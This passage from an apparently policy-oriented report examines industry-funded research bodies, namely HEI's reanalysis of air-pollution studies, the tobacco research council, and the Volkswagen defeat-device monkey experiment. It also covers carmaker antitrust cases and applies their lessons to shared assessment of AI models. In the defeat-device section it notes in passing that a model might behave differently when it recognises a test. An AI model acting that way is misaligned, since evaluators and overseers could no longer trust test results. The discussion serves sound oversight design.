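The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because fine-particle levels in the cleanest and dirtiest cities differed by 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre in one study and 24.5 in the other.

### Where the results depended on the method

Krewski's team then added more detail on smoking, alcohol, marital status and exposure to dust and fumes at work, which hardly changed the estimated risk of death from all causes. This answered the critics' most common objection, although the occupational records were poor, with error rates above 15% in the Cancer Society's data.

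Other changes to the analysis had larger effects. When the team added sulphur dioxide to its model of the Cancer Society data, the relative risk of death from all causes linked to fine particles fell to 1.03 (0.95–1.13), which is compatible with no effect. The relative risk of death from heart and lung disease fell to 1.17, but its whole interval stayed above 1. Neighbouring cities also tend to have similar pollution and death rates, and adjusting for region gave a relative risk of 1.16 (0.99–1.37) for death from all causes.

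These results do not show that particles are harmless. Sulphur dioxide and fine particles both come from burning fuel and tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. HEI's reviewers also warned that adjusting for geography may remove too much of the effect of pollutants that spread across regions, as fine particles do. They agreed with Krewski's team that more than one part of the pollution mixture might be responsible for the deaths, and added that no single study of this kind could prove a cause.

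The reanalysis also produced a new finding, that the risk was higher among less educated people. In the Cancer Society data, the relative risk was 1.35 among people who had not finished high school and 1.06 among those with education beyond it. Participants in that study were better educated than the average American, so the original researchers pointed out that the study might have underestimated the risk to the whole population.

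Dockery, Pope and their colleagues praised the work but thought it went too far. They had opposed testing a long list of city characteristics, and wrote that the reanalysis at times seemed "an attempt to bludgeon the data until they succumbed". Their objection had merit, because the team tested 20 such characteristics, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance. But critics would not have trusted a reanalysis that tested only what the original researchers considered reasonable. The project handled this conflict fairly well by presenting its plan for public comment before the main work began and publishing the awkward results along with the reassuring ones.

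### What the reanalysis settled

The reanalysis showed that the records were generally good, the published numbers were reproducible, and the obvious rival explanations, such as smoking, did not account for them. It did not settle which pollutant did the harm, how much past exposure mattered compared with recent exposure, or whether risk rose linearly with concentration. The last question matters a great deal to a regulator deciding how strict to make a limit.

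Moolgavkar remained critical after sitting on the panel. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule 2012) summarises objections that Moolgavkar published in 2005 and 2007: the standard statistical model might not control properly for other risk factors, the relation might not be linear, and there were few observations at low pollution levels. These objections concern how to interpret the data, not whether the data are genuine, so the disagreement had at least narrowed.

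Later evidence mostly supported the original researchers. Francine Laden and colleagues extended the Six Cities Study to 1998 and again found a link between pollution and deaths, as HealthDay reported. HEI published a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society participants, which confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more common than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). Krewski and his colleague Richard Burnett joined the original researchers on a later paper by Pope, Burnett and colleagues. This suggests that the two groups had come to respect each other, but it also meant that Krewski and Burnett could not serve as independent checkers again.

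The argument over access to the data continued. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind both studies. In 2018 the EPA proposed to base important rules only on studies whose data outside scientists could check. In January 2021 it adopted a milder version that gave such studies more weight, but a federal court struck it down within a month.

Those who wanted open data had a reasonable complaint. HEI had given only one team access to the data, on one occasion, so a critic with a new idea in 2010 could not test it. But a rule against confidential data would have counted against two studies that had been audited more thoroughly than most public datasets. A permanent secure facility, where new teams could apply to test new questions, would have answered the complaint better than full secrecy or full release. The same solution could suit AI developers' records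 of how customers use their models, which also contain private information.

### How independent is it?

HEI takes money from companies whose products it studies and from the EPA, whose rules its research may support. HEI says it has complete autonomy in setting priorities and reaching conclusions, and HEI Energy says it vets committee members for bias and conflicts of interest. The reanalysis is better evidence of HEI's independence than these assurances, because HEI confirmed findings that industry had disputed and also published the sulphur dioxide results, which were inconvenient for the EPA.

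One well-run project cannot show that sponsors have no influence over which questions the institute studies. That influence would be hard to detect, because topics that a committee rejects produce no studies to examine. Much of the favourable testimony comes from HEI or its sponsors, and even GAO relied partly on the opinions of EPA and industry officials. People who live beside busy roads have no comparable role as funders, although the Lung Association and the car workers' union had a say in the reanalysis.

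Paying into HEI does not commit a company to HEI's standards elsewhere. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler are all listed as HEI sponsors, and they also funded their own diesel research group.

### Funding and standing in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Health Effects Institute still described its funding from government and industry as balanced, and reported more than 390 research projects since its founding. Its sponsor list in late 2025 included several EPA offices, including the Office of Research and Development. The EPA had announced in July that it was eliminating that office, so the list is weak evidence of what the agency was still paying. The research plan in the EPA's grant record ran only to 2025.

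The EPA also changed how it used health evidence. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it set air pollution limits. Estimates of the deaths that cleaner air would prevent had been a large part of the case for strict limits. The change gave HEI's research less weight in the decisions the EPA had helped fund it to inform, although it did not refute any of the findings.

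HEI's safeguards protect it well against any one company, but much less against a government that loses interest. An AI assessor with the same design would have the same weakness. Contributions fixed by law, a reserve fund or a second government sponsor would reduce the danger.

### What depended on the regulator's power

Much of HEI's design would work without a regulator. Private companies could set up one committee to commission studies and another to review them, put critics on the supervising panel, audit random samples in a secure facility and publish every result.

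The companies' reason to pay is harder to reproduce. No manufacturer can sell a new car in the United States unless the EPA certifies that it meets the emission limits. The carmakers knew that the agency would regulate them with or without good evidence, so they had an interest in good evidence. The limits also applied to all of them, which made it easier for competitors to share the cost. Since the government had once brought an antitrust case over their joint work on pollution controls, they probably felt safer cooperating in a body that included the regulator.

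The findings also mattered because the EPA had the authority to act on them. The reanalysis had a deadline because the agency had to review its standards, and everyone involved knew the result could affect what companies would have to do. Without a pending regulatory decision, a shared assessor for AI might produce careful reports that no developer had to act on.

The parallel with AI is weaker on access to data. The carmakers paid half of HEI's core budget, but the disputed records belonged to Harvard and the Cancer Society, and industry wanted them opened. The two institutions agreed to cooperate without an order from the EPA, but under pressure from the agency, Congress and industry, at a time when some critics were demanding full public release. In AI, the companies paying for the assessor would also hold the evidence, so they would be asking for an audit of themselves. A developer would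 have much less reason to agree unless a government could penalize refusal.

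## Industry research bodies that misled the public

The Health Effects Institute gets half of its core budget from the agency that regulates its other sponsors. Companies have also set up joint research bodies on their own, with no sponsor that would benefit from findings unfavorable to the industry. American cigarette makers announced one in 1954 and used it for decades to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking kills. German carmakers founded another in 2007, and it commissioned an experiment using a car that Volkswagen had rigged. In both cases, the companies competed for customers but wanted the same findings, so their rivalry did not keep the research honest.

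### The cigarette makers' committee

The chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December 1953. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives feared for their industry's existence. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. With the firm's help, they formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

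The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) that the companies also agreed that none of them would "seek a competitive advantage" by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than others. A company with a less risky cigarette would normally want to tell smokers about the risks of its competitors' products. The agreement removed that incentive, so the public lost one way it might have learned about those risks from the industry.

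On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" by scientists of unimpeachable integrity. Hill & Knowlton was blunter in an internal memo from the period, describing the underlying purpose of any activity at that stage as "reassurance of the public". The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted the memo after a congressman released it.

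The fullest account of what followed comes from a lawsuit that the US government brought in 1999 against nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their joint organisations, including the council. It sued under RICO, a law that Congress wrote mainly against organised crime. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers, partly by suppressing research. She rejected some of the government's claims, finding no proof, for example, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The appeal court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, and the companies' counsel told it that they were not challenging any finding of fact.

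### Grants, special projects and lawyers

By 1994 the council had awarded more than $220 million to over 1,380 research projects, according to its head, James Glenn. Much of this was real science. In The Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research*, a defender of the grants argued that tobacco tainted the money no more than Ford cars tainted a grant from the Ford Foundation. Opponents of the industry conceded that the basic research was solid, but called it a ploy to prolong the debate over whether smoking causes disease. Others said the council deliberately supported research that blamed disease on other causes.

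Both sides could have been right about the grants, because a study of how lung cells repair themselves may be excellent and still have no bearing on whether people should stop smoking. A company that funds a thousand such studies can truthfully say that it spends millions on health research and that scientists still have much to learn. No single grant looks improper, so an outsider who checks them one by one will miss the pattern.

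The council also funded what it called special projects. The appeal court described evidence that these were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses the companies could use in court. According to SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, Haines, a plaintiff in an earlier lawsuit, presented evidence that the industry diverted research that might implicate smoking into this secret division. If so, the council's public programme could look open because the risky research was done elsewhere.

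Lawyers ran much of this system. Kessler found that they told scientists what research they should and should not do, and vetted papers to protect the companies' interests. They also found friendly scientific witnesses, subsidised them with grants and often hid their ties to the industry. Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) reproduces the passage. American courts usually protect confidential communications between a lawyer and a client, so a company could try to keep an unwelcome study out of a trial by treating it as legal advice. Kessler called the companies' claims to this protection baseless.

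The tobacco manufacturers created a separate body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, to study secondhand smoke. They set it up in a way that would "hide" their involvement, according to findings that the U.S. Department of Justice quoted in its Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. The center's influential papers did not disclose its connection to the industry.

The companies' public criticism of other people's science could be dishonest too. The Tobacco Institute, their joint lobbying body, claimed that a 1981 study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer contained a statistical error. Kessler found that industry consultants told the institute and two of the companies that the study was correct and that the institute knew at the time there was no such error. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* gives the appeal court's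 summary of this.

### Forty years of an "open question"

For more than forty years the companies said that the link between smoking and lung cancer was an open question and that more research was needed. In 1954 that was partly true. Kessler accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964, when the US Surgeon General published a report on smoking and health. But the companies had "documented a large number of known carcinogens" in cigarette smoke by the time they published the Frank Statement, and they kept learning more from their own research. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the strategy gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

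The appeal court held that even a partly true statement can be fraud if its author means it to mislead. This matters for any shared assessment of a disputed risk, because "more research is needed" is almost always true, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the person saying it is withholding an answer.

Liggett, a smaller manufacturer, eventually admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and cooperated with the government against the other companies. Kessler therefore saw no need for an injunction against it. The other companies had good reason to fear such a defection, and the Tobacco Institute's executive committee had stressed internally that a united front was "of prime importance".

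A 1998 settlement with American states required the companies to dissolve the council, although Probe (1999) reported that it was still answering its telephone the following year. The council's publicist had called it a highly respected body that supported independent scientists, but Judge H. Lee Sarokin, who presided over an earlier smoker's lawsuit, had called it "nothing but a hoax created for public relations purposes". Kessler's order barred the companies from recreating the council in form or function and required them to publish corrections. The corrective advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, and a later order put signs in about 200,000 shops until June 2025 (71 years after the Frank Statement), according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

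### The German carmakers' diesel experiment

Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW founded the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector (EUGT, its German initials), and the parts maker Bosch also took part. Fortune (2018) called it a research and lobby group. In 2012 the World Health Organization classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. Two years later EUGT paid for an experiment meant to show that newer diesel technology had made the exhaust less harmful.

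The Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque, New Mexico, carried out the work. Ten macaque monkeys spent four-hour sessions in sealed chambers, with cartoons to entertain them. They breathed diluted fumes from a new Volkswagen Beetle and, some weeks later, from an older Ford F-250 pickup (Hall and Bale 2018). The researchers then checked the animals' airways and blood for signs of inflammation.

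Volkswagen had fitted the Beetle with a defeat device, software that turned up the pollution controls when it detected a laboratory test and turned them down at other times. Another Fortune article (2018) put the car's emissions at 40 times the legal limit, a figure consistent with driving on the road. The monkeys were therefore breathing cleaner exhaust than the car produced on the road. If they had stayed healthy, the result would have applied only to the Beetle's exhaust under laboratory conditions.

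The experiment seems to have gone against its sponsors. The monkeys showed more inflammation after breathing the Beetle's fumes than after breathing the Ford's, according to DW, which was relaying a report in the newspaper *Bild*. This does not prove that new diesels are worse than old ones. The scientists did not know about the software, so they did not know what they were testing. Ten animals and two vehicles are also a weak basis for a claim about diesel engines in general. And if all the animals breathed the Beetle's exhaust first, as Hall and Bale's account suggests, the order of the sessions could have affected the result.

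Daimler and BMW did not know about the defeat device either, according to GoAuto (2018). They had paid, through the joint body, for a test that Volkswagen had made meaningless. Volkswagen sold the software in millions of cars, so buying a Beetle anonymously from a dealer would not have helped. To detect the device, the researchers would have had to compare the car's exhaust in the laboratory with its exhaust on an ordinary drive. AI evaluators face a similar problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

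The public learned nothing from the experiment for more than three years. Fortune reported that the companies chose not to release the results, while Volkswagen said that the researchers had never managed to publish a complete study. An email quoted in the Irish Times' *10 monkeys and a rigged Beetle* gives Volkswagen's account some support. In August 2016, almost a year after Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices, EUGT's director, Michael Spallek, wrote to the laboratory that it was time to finish the report and discuss the study's problems "in a scientific way ASAP". It is therefore uncertain whether anyone suppressed the study, but a body with a firm duty to publish would have had to explain the delay.

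EUGT dissolved in 2017. In January 2018 *The New York Times* revealed the experiment, and Volkswagen apologised for exposing the monkeys to fumes, blaming the misconduct and poor judgement of individuals. DieselNet's *Volkswagen animal tests* objected to the general outrage and said there was no indication that the industry's money had biased the research. It noted that the same laboratory had run rat experiments for ACES, a respected study of modern diesel engines in which the Health Effects Institute took part. That is a fair defence of the laboratory, whose scientists apparently obtained a result their sponsors did not want, but the car used in the experiment had biased it before they began.

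### How true results can mislead

A propagandist can mislead the public by selectively disclosing genuine results, without rigging a test or falsifying a number. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a mathematical model of this strategy, with the tobacco industry in mind, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

They started from a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman had applied to science. In the model, scientists compare two treatments. They know how well the old one works but not whether the new one is better or worse. The new one is in fact better. Scientists who favour the new treatment try it on some patients and share their results. Those who favour the old one keep using it, which teaches them nothing about the new one. Everyone updates their beliefs based on the results they see, using the standard rules of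 probability.

Weatherall and colleagues added policymakers and a propagandist to the model. The policymakers do no research and listen to some or all of the scientists. The propagandist can mislead the policymakers by running studies and publishing only those in which the new treatment happens to do badly, or by publicising unlucky results from honest scientists. Either way, the policymakers can become confident in the wrong answer even while the scientists are converging on the right one.

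Suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. By chance, the new treatment will succeed in fewer than half the patients in about 17% of 10-patient studies, but in only about 2% of 100-patient studies. Someone with money for 1,000 patients could pay for ten studies of 100 and would probably get no misleading results. The same money would pay for a hundred studies of 10, about 17 of which would be misleading. Even ten studies of 10 patients will usually yield one or two misleading results to publicise, while a single study of 100 rarely will.

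Seeing only some of the studies can greatly change an official's conclusion. Suppose ten small studies of a treatment produce 7, 6, 4, 8, 6, 5, 7, 3, 6 and 8 successes, or 60 out of 100, and the official starts out thinking the true success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. Each success should multiply the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure should divide them by 1.5. An official who sees all ten studies ends up with odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the treatment. One who sees only the studies with 4 and 3 successes ends up with odds of about 11 to 1 against it, and would need to see three more studies with 6 successes each to return to even odds.

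Suppose an industry runs ten such studies every year and publicises only those with fewer than five successes. By the same arithmetic, an official who also reads two honest studies a year will, on average, drift towards the wrong answer, while one who reads three will drift towards the right one.

Real officials are less trusting than the imaginary ones in the model, and usually discount a study they know an interested company paid for. That may be why the cigarette makers hid their role in the Center for Indoor Air Research. Weatherall and colleagues also note a common view that such simplified models can show, at best, how something could happen. Their model can't measure how much the tobacco industry's strategy delayed regulation, but it does show that checking whether each published study is genuine, as the auditors of the Six Cities data did, will not catch this kind of deception. Journalists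 can even mislead readers in the same way by accident, when they try to be fair and give equal space to both sides of a question on which the evidence is lopsided, and people writing a joint report could make the same mistake.

### Safeguards and where they fail

The two cases show several methods of manipulation, and each calls for a different safeguard.

| Method | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
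| Choosing harmless questions | Council grants for basic research that could not show whether cigarettes cause disease | People independent of the sponsors choose the questions |
| Funding distracting research | Critics' charge that the council favoured work on other causes of smokers' diseases | Independent choice of questions, with a public account of how each study bears on the dispute |
| Lawyers' control over projects | The council's special projects | Contracts that give the scientists control of the analysis and the right to publish |
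| Withholding results | Suppressed tobacco research | Registration in advance and full publication |
| Using uncertainty to delay action | The "open question" position | A date for the decision and a standard of evidence, both fixed beforehand |
| Supplying an unrepresentative product | The Beetle with a defeat device | Independent checks that the product behaves the same way outside the test |

Registering a study means publicly recording its question, method and planned analysis before anyone collects data. If a registered study never appears, outsiders can ask what happened to it. But a sponsor can run a private trial first and register only the studies it expects to go well. This was slow with cigarettes, because a study of cancer takes years, but an AI developer can test its own model in an afternoon, see the score, and then invite outsiders to run the same test under strict rules. Registration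 would work for AI only if it also covered the developer's internal tests, and outsiders would need access to the company's computing records to check that it did.

Full publication would have exposed the special projects, but it would not have improved the council's ordinary grants, where the problem was the research questions. It also doesn't stop a propagandist from picking two studies with misleading chance results out of a complete public record. To prevent that, someone has to pool all the results and publish the total, and officials have to read the total instead of the press release. Some findings may also be withheld, because companies have genuine secrets and some findings about AI could help criminals. But a developer that can redact an evaluator's findings can also hide embarrassing ones. An independent person could judge each proposed deletion, which would at least take the decision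 away from the company.

Independent choice of questions is the most important of these safeguards, and sponsors have repeatedly found ways around it. The US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its research on a less hazardous cigarette. It believed that they had expertise it lacked and would have to put the results into practice, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. That paper's main subject is a similar case, in which federal dental researchers planned a programme against tooth decay in contact with the sugar industry. Both programmes concentrated on making a product less harmful, which suited the companies better than research on persuading people to consume less of it. (The tobacco committee had also hired its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, from the sugar industry's research foundation.)

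A later case is more awkward for supporters of joint fact-finding. The US Food and Drug Administration commissioned the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, to report on tobacco products that might reduce harm. Philip Morris asked to contribute, stressing that all stakeholders should be involved, and the committee invited it and other tobacco companies to share information. The companies used lawyers and consultants to prepare their messages and were satisfied with the report. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* argues that the invitation treated the industry and the health establishment as two legitimate but polarised sides that needed skilful mediation.

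Joint fact-finding treats the parties to a dispute in much the same way, so a party that already knows the answer can exploit it. Requiring a company to give full access to its internal research as a condition of taking part would be better than excluding industry, since companies often have the data and the expertise. The cigarette makers could hardly have met that condition in 1954, because their own files contradicted their advertisement. A frontier developer could meet it by giving the joint experts every internal test of the model in question, including the abandoned ones. The experts would still depend on the developer's word that the set was complete, unless they could also search its records and question its staff.

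## Carmakers' joint work on pollution control under antitrust law

Competitors who do research together can break the law even if they report every result honestly. Antitrust law forbids companies from agreeing not to compete, including on safety. Authorities have twice accused carmakers of using joint technical work on pollution control to avoid competing with each other. The US government sued the American manufacturers in 1969, and the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, fined German ones in 2021.

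### Why an agreement about safety can be illegal

Suppose two carmakers could each fit a $10 device that cuts exhaust fumes. If only one fits it, the other may lose customers, and a regulator may notice that the device works and require it on every car. Each company has a reason not to be last. If they agree to wait a year, both save money and neither risks losing customers to the other. The cigarette makers' agreement not to advertise less risky brands removed the same kind of competitive pressure.

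Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the key element is the agreement. A company that decides alone to delay a product does not break section 1.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output without hearing the companies' justification, because such agreements are so likely to harm competition. Under the rule of reason, which applies in most antitrust cases, courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. They normally use this test when companies work together to produce something, so it would probably cover a joint laboratory. Courts may also exempt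 a limit on output from the per se rule if they have little experience of that type of arrangement, or if the product could not exist without it, as when sports teams agree on the rules of the game.

Under the rule of reason, a company has to show a benefit to competition, such as a better or cheaper product, and public safety may not count. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to quote a price before a client had hired them, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and refused to make an exception for work that affects public safety. Congress had already decided, when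 it passed the act, that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was dangerous. The court did accept that ethical norms which regulate and promote competition may fall under the rule of reason, so a professional rule against falsifying test results might qualify.

### The American smog case

American carmakers began sharing their patents on pollution controls under an agreement of 1 July 1955, made through the Automobile Manufacturers Association. They also exchanged technical reports. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) lists more than twenty pages of reports, including one by General Motors on trapping petrol vapour with charcoal and one by Toyota on catalytic converters. Much of this was clearly real engineering, and the federal government had encouraged the companies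 to work together.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association, in what became known as the "smog conspiracy" case. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls, according to The Pop History Dig. Time's *Autos* reported three main accusations:

- The companies could have fitted a device that returns unburned fuel from the crankcase to the engine a year before they did, but agreed to wait until the 1963 models. It cost the buyer $5 to $10.
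- Executives falsely claimed that it was "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The companies fitted them only because outside firms had developed similar devices.
- The companies used the patent agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control patents.

If the accusations were true, patent sharing would have made the delay easier to maintain. A company that has to share its inventions with every rival gains little by inventing first, and an outside inventor who faces a single group of buyers has less reason to invent. But sharing can also spread a good device quickly. All the companies fitted the crankcase device without paying royalties to General Motors, which had developed it.

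The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted. That was a reasonable concern, because a company sued over one joint project will be wary of the next, even if it would be useful.

No court decided whether the companies had delayed the devices. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the same district court, the two sides then negotiated for eight months and settled the civil case through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. Several states and cities tried to block it because they wanted a judgment or an admission of liability, which would have helped them sue for three times their losses. The companies would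 not settle on those terms, and the court approved the decree in October 1969 without an admission. But it ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that others could seek it by subpoena.

The State of Washington (1970) and fourteen other states brought their own case against the same defendants to the Supreme Court. In the private litigation, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs relied on the 1955 agreement and on loosely defined acts of delay, but conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

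### How the consent decree changed

The 1969 decree stopped the four companies and their association from sharing confidential information about emission controls. It also barred them from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on emission and safety standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The decree therefore restricted some exchanges of facts as well as agreements to delay.

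In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let these restrictions lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and Judge Jesse Curtis set the deal aside because the department had skipped the public explanation and comment that the law required. A modified judgment in 1982 distinguished more clearly between research and collusion. It barred the companies from agreeing to limit the development of pollution controls, delay installing them, or restrain one another's decisions about installation dates, but it allowed joint research and development that was otherwise lawful.

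The judgment also let the companies make joint statements to regulators but barred them from agreeing to withhold individual ones. A company that disagreed with its rivals about whether a standard was achievable could therefore still tell the government. The companies had to send the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements, including any that restricted publicity about their research. Anyone could ask for a royalty-free licence to the older patents covered by the 1955 agreement, and the association had to give the EPA the listed technical reports. The judgment expired after five years.

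The carmakers had begun funding the Health Effects Institute before the court relaxed the decree. Its health studies did not require them to share their designs for cleaner engines with one another, so this was probably one of the safer kinds of joint research for them.

### The German carmakers' tank sizes

Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW, the companies behind the monkey experiment, also held regular technical meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust. Their system sprayed a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust better, but the car would need a larger tank or more frequent refills. Smaller tanks saved weight, fuel and space.

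On 25 June 2009 the companies agreed on small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres, according to the European Commission's official summary of its decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021, in Polish). They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, so most manufacturers would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres. Agreeing on tank size and range therefore came close to agreeing on how much AdBlue a car would use. A car that used 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres would have needed a 15-litre tank, or a refill after about 6,700 kilometres with a 10-litre one.

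The companies knew that more AdBlue could clean the exhaust beyond the legal standard in some real driving conditions. They shared the view, based on the data, that AdBlue use would rise as the rules became stricter. On that basis, they signalled to one another that they would not aim to do better than the standards in force. They also exchanged figures on tank size, range and expected AdBlue use for their models. The Commission counted the infringement as ending on 1 October 2014, when the companies confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank.

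BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) gives a more favourable account of the talks. The company said that they were meant to get the petroleum industry to build a convenient network for refilling AdBlue. It also said that the talks were open and had no influence on its products, and that it fitted most vehicles with two tanks. The Commission agreed that actual tanks stayed much larger than the companies had discussed. That was no defence, because the Commission treated the conduct as an infringement "by object", meaning that the agreement was unlawful by its nature. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that such an agreement is unlawful even if it is never carried out.

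The Commission dropped a charge concerning filters for petrol cars because it lacked evidence. It found no sign that the companies had coordinated their use of illegal defeat devices, and it did not decide whether their cars met emission standards, according to the press release reproduced in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

The fines were still large. The Commission took 16% of each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with the system, multiplied it by the 5.27 years of the infringement, and added another 16% of those sales. The total is almost exactly one year's sales of those cars. The Commission then gave every company a 20% reduction, because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and a 10% reduction for settling. BMW paid €372.8 million. Volkswagen paid €502.4 million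 after a further 45% reduction for its cooperation. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) also reports that reduction. Daimler took part throughout but escaped its entire fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. Companies in joint technical talks therefore have to expect that a rival may give its notes to regulators.

### What the Commission allowed

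Because the case was the first of its kind, the European Commission's competition department also told the companies which of their joint activities it would not investigate further. The Commission's guidance letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), gave reasons for each.

| Joint activity | Main reason for not objecting |
|---|---|
| Developing a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company set the software up for its own models |
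| Concentrating joint development on liquid systems like theirs | Each company could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardising the opening for refilling the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent effect on cleaning |
| Writing shared specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and any company could demand more |
| Discussing quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one product for all the cars |
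| Discussing how to warn drivers to refill | Buyers were unlikely to choose a car by its warning system |
| Planning the supply of AdBlue | Acceptable if the companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| Preparing a common position on future emission laws | Acceptable if they used it only to influence legislation |

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said the letter would also serve as guidance for companies outside the cartel, MLex reported. But the letter expressed the department's views and was not a formal decision, so it gives other industries limited protection.

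### Finding facts and agreeing how to act on them

The two cases suggest that competitors can usually establish facts together if each remains free to decide how far and how fast to act on them. Carmakers could jointly measure how much pollution a device removes, what it costs and whether it lasts 50,000 miles, but they could not agree to hold off installing it until 1963 or to clean exhaust no better than the law required. Shared minimum standards carry less antitrust risk than shared limits on performance. By the same reasoning, AI developers could build a common test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results if each decided for itself whether to release its model.

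The line is less clear when a fact about a product also reveals a company's plans. The size of next year's AdBlue tank is a technical detail, but a rival can also infer from it how hard the company intends to compete. BMW said it had accepted a fine for "excessive transparency", although transparency is what joint fact-finding is supposed to provide. An independent body can reduce the problem by collecting each company's data confidentially and releasing only combined figures. That works for estimating demand, but it would be little use for identifying which company's AI model is dangerous. Testing finished models instead of discussing planned ones would avoid some of the difficulty.

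A joint finding can also serve as an agreement to delay. If every manufacturer tells a regulator that a device is technologically impossible, they can all avoid installing it without explicitly agreeing to do so. The regulator may not be able to tell from the wording whether the statement is useful evidence or a lie that amounts to collusion. Outside experts and a right to publish dissent would make a false consensus harder to maintain. The 1982 judgment similarly protected dissent by barring the companies from agreeing to withhold individual statements.

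Neither case tested an agreement to be more careful than the law requires. In both, the authorities thought the companies had cooperated to give the public less protection. Rivals that agreed to hold back a dangerous product would be restricting competition to give the public more protection, and *Professional Engineers* suggests that an American court might reject that defence. This is the central problem in the 2026 dispute over whether AI companies may agree to pause, which Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Emission limits avoid this problem because the government sets the standard and the date, and companies that restrict their output to comply with a law do not violate antitrust law.

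## Sceptics and worried experts examining their disagreement together

Even if competitors can lawfully establish facts together, they may draw different conclusions from them. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American non-profit that studies how well people predict events, tested how much a careful exchange of evidence would narrow disagreements about the danger of AI. It used adversarial collaboration, a method from academic psychology in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants had no rival products to protect and needed no company's secrets, so agreement should have been easier for them than for frontier developers.

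### How the study worked

The study followed a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in summer 2022. Specialists and generalist forecasters in the tournament disagreed widely about threats to humanity. Many of the generalists were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

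The follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk over the next century. The "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The researchers chose people with opposing views, so the two groups' medians don't show what specialists or forecasters in general believe.

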